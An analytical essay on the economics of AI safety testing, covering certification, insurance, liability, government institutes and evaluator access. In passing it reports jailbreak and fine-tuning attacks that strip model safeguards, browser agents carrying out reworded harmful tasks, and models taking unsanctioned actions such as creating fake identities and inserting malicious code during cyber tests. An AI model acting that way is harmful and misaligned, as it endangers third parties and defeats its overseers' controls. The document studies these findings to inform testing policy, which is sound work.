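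In 1894 Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' associations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The first product he tested was asbestos paper, which its maker claimed was fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbent. In 1895 his team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 per test.

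The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It sent favourable results to insurers, so manufacturers that wanted insurers to accept their products had a reason to apply. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and about half of the products did. In 1906 UL began to label approved products, and its inspectors visited factories to check that later goods matched the sample. UL issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923. Insurers and building-code authorities now commonly require UL certification, according to Designing Buildings' *Underwriters Laboratories UL*.

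Fire insurers supported fire tests because fires cost them money. UL acknowledges in its own history that its work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Inhaling asbestos later proved deadly, a danger that fire tests could not have revealed.

### How crash-test ratings changed cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that car insurers fund, has published crash-test ratings since 1995. Carmakers don't need a good rating to sell a car, but they design with the tests in mind because they know buyers consult the ratings, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

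The clearest evidence comes from the small overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012. A car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour with a quarter of its width, as it might hit a tree. At first, about 10% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

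*Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight car models before and after their redesign. Carmakers had reinforced the occupant compartment in all eight, and the structure was pushed 6 to 45 centimetres less far into the compartment in a crash. Three of the redesigns still increased the risk of injury, because the carmakers had not adapted the seat belts and airbags to how the new structure moved in a crash.

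By 2023 nearly every vehicle tested earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. IIHS was evaluating its own programme, and other improvements in newer cars may explain part of the difference. But the study covered all frontal crashes, so the effect is probably larger in the type of crash the test simulates.

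Some carmakers had improved only what IIHS measured. The test originally covered the driver's side. When IIHS crashed seven good-rated small SUVs on the passenger's side, only one would have earned a good rating there, and the Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor. IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017, and carmakers improved that side too. Federal standards for head restraints and roof strength later became similar to IIHS's requirements, according to IIHS (2025), so voluntary ratings can also prepare the way for a law.

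### How a contract, a premium or a lawsuit makes testing pay

Suppose a hospital will sign a $500,000-a-year contract for an AI agent only if the supplier has it independently tested. At a 20% profit margin, the supplier would earn $100,000 a year from the contract, so a $30,000 test pays for itself. The hospital has to specify the test in the contract, because a supplier could meet a vague demand for "appropriate testing" with a cheap question set. If the agent runs on another company's model, the supplier may also need evidence from that developer. A hospital chain might be able to insist on this evidence, but a start-up has little power to negotiate with OpenAI.

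An insurer can reward testing with lower premiums. If a company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year and has to charge more than that. If testing and the resulting fixes halve the chance, the insurer can lower the premium by about $50,000, more than enough to pay for a $30,000 test. But if the insurer can't tell which companies test well, it has to charge them all the same premium.

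Insurers may also care about risks that no single customer would pay to reduce. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours. The owner gets only part of that benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gets much more of it. Similarly, an insurer with a thousand customers who all use one AI model has a strong reason to want that model tested.

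Courts act after the harm. American judges often decide whether a company was negligent with a rule from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose:

**skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost < probability of harm × size of harm**

Under this rule, a developer was negligent if it skipped a $10,000 test that would have removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of $50 million in harm, because the expected harm of $50,000 exceeded the cost of the test. The injured person would also have to prove that the test would have found the problem and that finding it would have prevented the injury.

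A developer can't rely on the defense that most competitors don't test either. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had such radios, but the court said that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage testing, because a bad result is evidence that the company knew about the danger. Trout describes cases in which lawyers provided by cyber insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Laws that require companies to disclose incidents and safeguards make it harder to avoid creating such evidence.

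### Certificates for AI agents

The closest AI equivalent of the UL label is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. According to the company's launch statement in Insurance Journal (2025), audits identify an agent's weaknesses and estimate its risk before a business deploys it, and the price and availability of insurance depend on the results.

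AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in areas such as security, reliability and privacy, according to Zeltser's independent assessment, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Auditors review a company each year, and AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter. These checks resemble UL's factory visits, but software changes faster than most electrical goods, and an update may alter an agent the day after its test.

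The accounting firm KPMG says one of its agents went through more than 900 technical tests for the certificate. The tests covered false answers, harmful content and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. They found no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to a KPMG executive cited by CFO Dive.

At least five companies have announced that they hold an AIUC-1 certificate: KPMG, the coding companies Lovable and Cursor, and, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026), the financial software company BlackLine and the audit software company Fieldguide. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, names five other audit firms in the scheme. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering a certification. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists certified companies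 in a public registry.

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell or hold the certificate. It shows some commercial interest in certification, but not whether certified agents cause fewer losses or how often buyers have refused uncertified ones.

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. The company seeking certification also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took money from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That gives AIUC an incentive to test carefully, but the incentive is strong only if AIUC bears much of the loss instead of passing it to other insurers.

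### Insurers exclude AI faster than they price it

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and says it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

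More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, it applies to any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI.

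Insurers may choose not to use an approved exclusion. In September 2026 most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Few businesses seem to have replaced the cover they may lose. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says most have not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

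Exclusions have a mixed effect on testing. A business without cover pays for its own losses, so it has more reason to prevent them. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to carefully tested and untested agents, so it offers no discount for testing and no guidance on which tests to run. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, instead recommends that insurers make risk management a condition of full cover.

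A few insurers have started to assess AI risks. According to CSIS, Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they manage AI, and Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. It added such cover to its intellectual property policy in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). But the largest of these specialist policies pay only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

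According to CSIS, insurers are cautious because generative AI fails three of the nine criteria in a standard test of insurability: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see how customers use and control their AI. A fault in one widely used model could also cause thousands of claims at once. Better testing would help most with the lack of visibility, since insurers could rely on evidence instead of customers' promises.

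Cyber insurance went through similar difficulties and took about 20 years to mature. CSIS says insurers never built a good system for verifying customers' security. Trout is more positive, because cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on certain requirements, such as a second login step. Even if Trout is right, 20 years would be far too long for AI testing.

### Purchasing terms and lawsuits

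CSIS calls it "utterly routine" for businesses to refuse suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant insurance. If insurers required safety testing, many suppliers would need it to win contracts. Most commercial contracts are private, though, so it is hard to tell how many already require AI testing.

Governments can set similar terms when they buy AI. In April 2025 the White House's budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it in "high-impact" decisions, such as those that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This can make suppliers test, for example, whether a system wrongly denies someone a benefit, but an agency buying such a system has less reason to ask whether the model behind it could help make a weapon.

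The number of American lawsuits related to generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS cites from Testudo, an AI insurance company. Testudo has an interest in showing that the risk is growing, and many of the lawsuits have little to do with safety testing. For example, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was about books it had copied for training, and testing for dangerous abilities would not have prevented that copying.

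The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI, alleging in part that it squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a competing Google product. If a court found OpenAI negligent for cutting the tests short, every developer would have a financial reason to allow enough time for them. An allegation alone gives a weaker reason, and a private settlement would leave open whether cutting tests short is negligent.

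In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI. CSIS says the investigation covers a wide range of the company's activities, so it is weak evidence that regulators will punish poor testing in particular.

### Harm to people outside the contract

A bank that buys an AI agent worries about leaked customer data, wrong answers and unauthorised payments. The tests KPMG describes address these concerns, as do the new insurance products, which cover poor performance, false answers and liability to third parties, according to *Gallagher Re*, a summary of the reinsurance broker's report. None of this gives the bank much reason to pay for an uplift trial in biology. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's Safety and Society requirements, so a certificate that mentions wider harms may involve little testing for them.

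Liability to third parties gives companies some reason to protect outsiders, but only up to what they and their insurers can pay. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, 200 times as much as the largest specialist AI policies would pay. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, 3% of that loss. OpenAI could pay more from its own assets, but no company could pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which Trout estimates cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

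Buyers have even less influence over free open-weight models. Someone who downloads one usually pays nothing and signs no purchase contract, so the developer loses no sale by skipping safety tests. A hospital that builds a product on the model may test it for its own purposes, but by then anyone else could have downloaded it, including criminals who want help with an attack and have no reason to demand a safety certificate.

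### Liability and compulsory insurance

Trout argues that governments could correct much of this by changing who pays. Under no-fault liability, a developer would owe compensation for certain catastrophes even if nobody could prove negligence. Governments could also require developers to carry enough insurance that even those with few assets could not ignore the largest risks. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from a larger insurance market, but completed the underlying research before joining and without its funding.

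In the earlier example, a start-up had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling a $100 billion disaster, but its own expected loss was at most $10,000 a year. If the law made the start-up liable and required $10 billion of cover, its insurer would pay out an average of $1 million a year. If the insurer could verify that testing had removed the risk, the start-up could save about $1 million a year in premiums, a hundred times the $10,000 that testing could save it without the insurance requirement.

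Insurers would first have to offer that much cover. Trout suggests that AI companies set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to insure and monitor one another. If they refused, the government could require a shared insurance pool. Without either, the largest companies would probably insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which are not independent enough to check them properly.

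Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report had estimated once in 20,000. The insurers proved roughly right. But reactors are few, easy to find and licensed, while AI models are numerous and change constantly. Trout is responding to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety risks in a way that encourages companies to reduce them.

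A $10 billion policy would also cover only a tenth of the disaster in the example. CSIS proposes that the government eventually cover catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers can bear, as it does for nuclear accidents. If that cover were free and unconditional, developers would have little reason to reduce the largest risks, so the government would need to require testing in return.

Compulsory insurance could extend to open-weight models if developers had to insure a model when they released it, even if they gave it away for free. Developers abroad might ignore the rule, and regulators could not recall copies already in circulation. The rule would also stop many harmless free projects unless it exempted weak models, and regulators would need at least a cheap test for dangerous capabilities to decide which models to exempt.

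## Shared testing by institutes, evaluators and free software

A small developer can check its model for dangerous abilities using a test that a government institute, an independent evaluator or a competitor has already built, often with free software. This saves it most of the cost of building a test, but it still has to run the test and bear the cost of any resulting safeguards and delay.

### Which parts of the bill sharing removes

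If N developers split the cost of building a test, each one pays:

**cost per developer = building cost ÷ N + set-up cost + running cost**

The Virology Capabilities Test cost about $400,000 to build. If each developer using it also spent $8,000 of an engineer's time setting it up and $1,000 running it, a developer that built the test alone would pay $409,000, while each of 20 developers sharing it would pay $29,000. With 100 developers, each would pay $13,000, of which $9,000 would be for set-up and running, so further sharing would save little.

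If 20 developers split the cost of the new questions in the $1 million programme described earlier, each would spend a total of $620,000. An auditor still has to examine each company separately, and a free hacking test can miss a dangerous ability if the developer runs it with too few tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

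A test that has become too easy for the leading models may still be hard enough for the open-weight models that follow. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight developers now have less time to adopt the leaders' tests.

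Sharing results saves money too. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a leading developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same tests on the same models. Four full runs of PaperBench would cost $38,000. If the first group published complete records, the other three could spend their combined $28,500 on something new. By April 2026 dozens of contributors had put results into the common format of the Every Eval Ever project. But developers can't learn what a new model can do from another model's results, so sharing helps buyers and researchers more than a developer preparing a release.

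### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, tests leading models before release for risks such as hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons. It had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute says it also tests open-weight models, builds free software and has more than £15 million for research grants.

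The British institute's American counterpart, CAISI (now CAISSI), has $10 million a year. ABC News puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, so that budget must be about $80 million. The difference will probably grow, because the British government promised its institute another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

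CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and its testers could work in classified settings. If the centre spent its entire current budget on about 23 evaluations a year, it would have about $440,000 for each. That could pay for a thorough set of agent tests but not for an uplift trial on the scale of Active Site's.

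Five developers have announced agreements with the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The Commerce Department later deleted its web page about the new agreements, but this doesn't necessarily mean the programme has ended, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The announcements named neither Meta nor any developer outside the United States.

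All five are large or well-funded companies that could pay for their own tests, so the agreements do much more to make testing thorough than to extend it to other developers. The centre could help those developers if it still published what it learns, and members of both parties have asked why it stopped. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked about the removal of two of the centre's directors and about an evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The American and British institutes had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, which anyone choosing a model for a company network would want to know.

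Some sharing continues. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed in partnership with the centre that should help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

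Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### Independent evaluators

Independent evaluators specialise more than the institutes do. METR studies whether models can work on their own for long periods and speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims, and SecureBio tests whether models can help with biological weapons. A developer would need all three organisations to cover all three subjects.

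Independent evaluators mostly test models from the same few developers. OpenAI named Apollo and SecureBio as testers of GPT-5.5, and METR's pilot on internal models covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR is funded mainly by donations and doesn't charge developers for evaluations, which protects its independence but limits how many models it can test. It spent ten business days on Mythos 5.1. At that rate, one team working without a break could test about 26 models a year, fewer than the combined releases of some leading developers and their competitors.

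Most small developers will therefore never have an evaluator's staff test their model. They are more likely to use the software that evaluators and institutes give away.

### Free software

Inspect, which the UK institute released in 2024, is a general program for testing AI models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, chooses the tools and steps the model may use, and decides how to score the result. Inspect then runs the model, keeps its actions inside an isolated environment and records every step. The tester can switch to a different model by changing a setting. More than a hundred ready-made tests are available for Inspect, which could save a developer much of the week that Kapoor and colleagues needed to get a single benchmark running.

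Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect it to lower costs significantly for new testing companies. They also see a commercial advantage for Britain, whose testers already know the software.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates a form of red teaming. The tester writes a few sentences describing a situation, such as an AI agent discovering fraud at the company it works for. One AI model plays the user and invents the files and tools, while the model under test responds. Another model reads the conversation and scores it for deception, flattery, help with harmful requests and other behaviour. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 descriptions. A start-up could run the same descriptions in a day without building a simulated company.

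Expert red teaming and uplift trials cost almost as much as before, because neither program supplies virologists, laboratories or secret test questions about weapons.

### Goodwill, rate limits and shallow access

An evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and one that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get access to the next model. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually arrange access through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

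Several testers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit. A full run of the UK institute's hacking puzzles allows up to 17.75 billion tokens. If the connection handled 2 million tokens a minute, the run would take one tester about six days. Four testers sharing it equally would each need about 25 days, but some evaluators get only days before a release.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access to the model itself:

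- With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access lets a tester examine the model's internal activity and train it further, for example to find out whether an ability it seems to lack is only hidden.

Testers mostly get black-box access, which makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but recommend grey-box access for a significant jump in ability and white-box access for a larger one. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word.

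Developers have reasons to refuse. A tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat the filters, and one that works for several developers might accidentally pass know-how between them. Developers' staff would also have to supervise the testers. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries manage these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and secure reading rooms. This is convincing for a company the size of Google, but a start-up may have no one to run such a system.

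### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious argument when a model can find flaws in widely used software, but it doesn't explain why a close ally couldn't test at the same time.

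Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute.

The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with Britain before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed this the next day. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

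Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the reversal, which was long enough to affect several models. The UK institute was the only outside tester that Anthropic named for Opus 4.7, so one phone call from a government could have removed all publicly known external testing of that model. METR did examine Mythos 5.1, but mainly for its ability to automate AI research. The UK institute can't force a company to cooperate without new legislation. The EU's AI Office already has legal power to demand access, so a British law of this kind would not be unusual.

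### Tests that nobody can publish

Some of the best tests have to stay secret. A detailed question about making a virus more infectious, together with its correct answer, could help someone trying to do it. Publishing even harmless questions can ruin a test, because developers train models on text from the internet. A model that could answer 40% of the questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them, would score 55% (25% plus 40% of the remaining 75%).

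A leak of a dangerous-capability evaluation causes a false alarm, which may cost the developer money but doesn't endanger anyone. A leaked refusal test is worse, because a developer can train its model to refuse exactly those questions without training it to refuse similar ones.

One solution is for the tester to keep the questions and run them itself. In July 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It measures performance in selected areas, but the same arrangement could work for safety tests. The developer has to trust the tester with an unreleased model, unless the tester trusts the developer with dangerous questions. Anthropic and the UK institute have worked together for years, but an unknown start-up would struggle to get either kind of trust,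 even though it may need the test more.

### How far a product builder can rely on the original tests

For a company that builds on another developer's model, the cheapest form of shared testing is to reuse the original developer's test results. Which results still apply depends on what the company changes.

Test results about a model's dangerous knowledge carry over fairly well to products built on it. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 thoroughly, with its refusals switched off, a legal assistant built on GPT-5.5 is unlikely to know much more virology than OpenAI found, so the company making the assistant has no reason to repeat the biology tests.

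Results about safeguards are much less durable, because fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) can remove them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on a harmless public set of instructions also raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. The model is old, and developers have since added checks to their own fine-tuning services, but they can't check what users do with downloaded weights.

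Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that a developer left out on purpose. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it. If it does, a test of the original model would understate what a modified copy can do.

Giving a model tools can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested models with a web browser on 100 harmful tasks. Models that refused a request in a chat window often carried it out in the browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent using GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks.

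| What the builder changes | Which original results still apply | What the builder should test |
|---|---|---|
| Its own instructions only | Dangerous knowledge, the developer's filters | Wrong answers and refusals in its own field |
| Tools or private data | Dangerous knowledge | Unauthorised actions, leaks, planted instructions |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's service | Dangerous knowledge, roughly; filters, if they stay on | Refusals, and any ability the training could improve |
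| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | Dangerous knowledge, as a minimum | All safeguards, and any ability the training could improve |

Even if the builder changes nothing, the developer's updates can make old results misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn. A careful builder would stay on a fixed version of the model and repeat its own tests before moving to a new one.

EU law requires little of companies that build products on existing models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning on ten examples can destroy a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computation.

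### How encryption became the default on the web

Web encryption shows how much free, shared tools can achieve when most companies need the same thing. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website so nobody in between can read or alter the page. To use it, a site needs a certificate from a trusted organisation confirming that the site's operator controls its address. Before 2015 most operators had to buy a certificate, often for $10 to several hundred dollars a year, then install and renew it by hand. Banks and shops usually did, but many other sites went without encryption.

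Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service whose founders included people from Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opened to the public in December 2015. A site places a file specified by the service's software at its address, and the software checks for it and issues a free certificate within seconds. Certificates originally lasted 90 days, and the software renewed them automatically.

Browsers then gave operators a reason to want one. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. Mozilla's data from Firefox users, which Let's Encrypt publishes, show what happened:

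| Date | Share of page loads that used HTTPS |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | About 39% |
| January 2017 | About 50% |
| December 2017 | 67% |
| December 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

Because the increase is measured in page loads, a few very popular sites could account for much of it. Let's Encrypt's growth suggests that small sites contributed too. It served 46 million websites in June 2017 with 11 staff and a budget of $2.61 million, or about 6 cents per site. By February 2020 it served 192 million with 13 staff and $3.35 million, or less than 2 cents per site.

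Free certificates were one of several causes. In 2014 Google began favouring encrypted sites in its search results and Cloudflare began offering its customers free encryption. Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance had also made many people want encryption. The share was already 39% when Let's Encrypt opened, but it grew fastest in 2017, when certificates were free and operators without one had begun to face a warning.

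AI testing shares some of these conditions. Inspect and Petri are free, running a question set is mostly automatic, and building one costs almost the same however many people use it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face could copy the browsers by putting a warning on every model above a certain size whose developer has published no safety tests. Cloud companies that sell access to many developers' models could do the same.

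But a computer can check a certificate in seconds, whereas nobody can automatically confirm that a model won't help make a weapon. Encryption also never required an operator to delay its website or remove a popular feature. In the earlier formula, Let's Encrypt cut the fixed cost F to almost nothing, the browser warnings raised the private benefit b, and the variable cost v was already close to zero. Free testing software lowers F too, but a bad result can still make v very large.

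Encryption also spread only in its cheap form. Some companies sold "extended validation" certificates, for which a person checked the legal identity of the business behind the site. Few sites used them, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying them prominently in the address bar. The free certificates are no evidence that a site's owner is honest. The Anti-Phishing Working Group reported that by the end of 2020 about 84% of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, used HTTPS. Similarly, if testing a model with any published question set were enough to remove its warning label on Hugging Face, the label's absence could be poor evidence that the model is safe.

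## Competition between developers and the time left for testing

Free tests reduce what a developer spends on testing, but a developer that delays a release to run them can still lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. In the earlier example, a week's delay to a new Anthropic model cost about $64 million. How long a developer will wait therefore depends largely on what it expects its competitors to do.

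### What a delay costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of a delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. Soon afterwards, the company found signs that a new model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In response, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

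OpenAI didn't say how much the pause cost in dollars. If a developer rented 100,000 H100 chips at $2.50 an hour each and left them idle for two weeks, it would lose $84 million. The loss is smaller when the developer can use the chips for something else, and OpenAI did continue with smaller training runs. But the new monitoring continues to add costs after the pause, and OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

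Hacking tests also take longer to prepare than they used to, because a model may attack something outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried, for example, to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project. To prevent this, a tester has to build a more secure environment first, while the developer waits.

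### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each can test quickly, or test fully and release four weeks later. Full testing saves a developer $150 million in accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. If both developers wait, each loses only $50 million from the delay, because most customers have no better model to switch to. If only one waits, it loses $250 million from the delay, or roughly $64 million a week, and its competitor gains $80 million from the customers who switch. The table shows each developer's result in millions of dollars, compared with both testing quickly.

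| | B tests fully | B tests quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: +100, B: +100 | A: −100, B: +80 |
| **A tests quickly** | A: +80, B: −100 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If A is sure that B will test fully, A does best by testing fully too, since $100 million is more than $80 million. If A is sure that B will rush, A should rush as well. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies prefer the careful outcome, but either may rush because it doesn't trust the other to wait. If p is the probability that B tests fully, then A should test fully only if:

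**100p − 100(1 − p) > 80p**

This is true when p is above five sixths, so A has to be more than 83% sure that B will test fully. More competitors make the problem worse. If A had four, each 95% likely to test fully, the chance that all four would do so is 0.95⁴, or 81%. If a single one that rushed could take all the customers, A would then rush too, because 81% is below the threshold, even though A trusted each competitor individually.

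Faster testing can remove the problem. If full testing took two weeks instead of four, A would lose $125 million by waiting when B didn't, which is less than the $150 million that testing saves. A would then test fully regardless of what B did.

All these payoffs are invented, and the $150 million saving is the most generous of them. A saving that large is plausible for tests that stop a coding agent from deleting a customer's files, but not for a biology test, which protects mostly outsiders. Without it, each developer would lose $50 million if both tested, and would do better by rushing whether or not its competitor tested. Reassurance that the competitor would test wouldn't help then, and only a penalty or a legal duty would change the decision. A company's claim that it would gladly test more if its competitors did is therefore more believable for coding-agent tests like these than for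 biology tests.

### How many days outside testers get

If competition shortens testing, the time outside testers get before a release should be among the first things cut. Some testers told Axios that they now get days, where they used to get weeks. The table gives examples of testing periods whose lengths have been published. All except the last come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen compiled a list from system cards and evaluators' reports with an AI model's help and spot-checked the entries.

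| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
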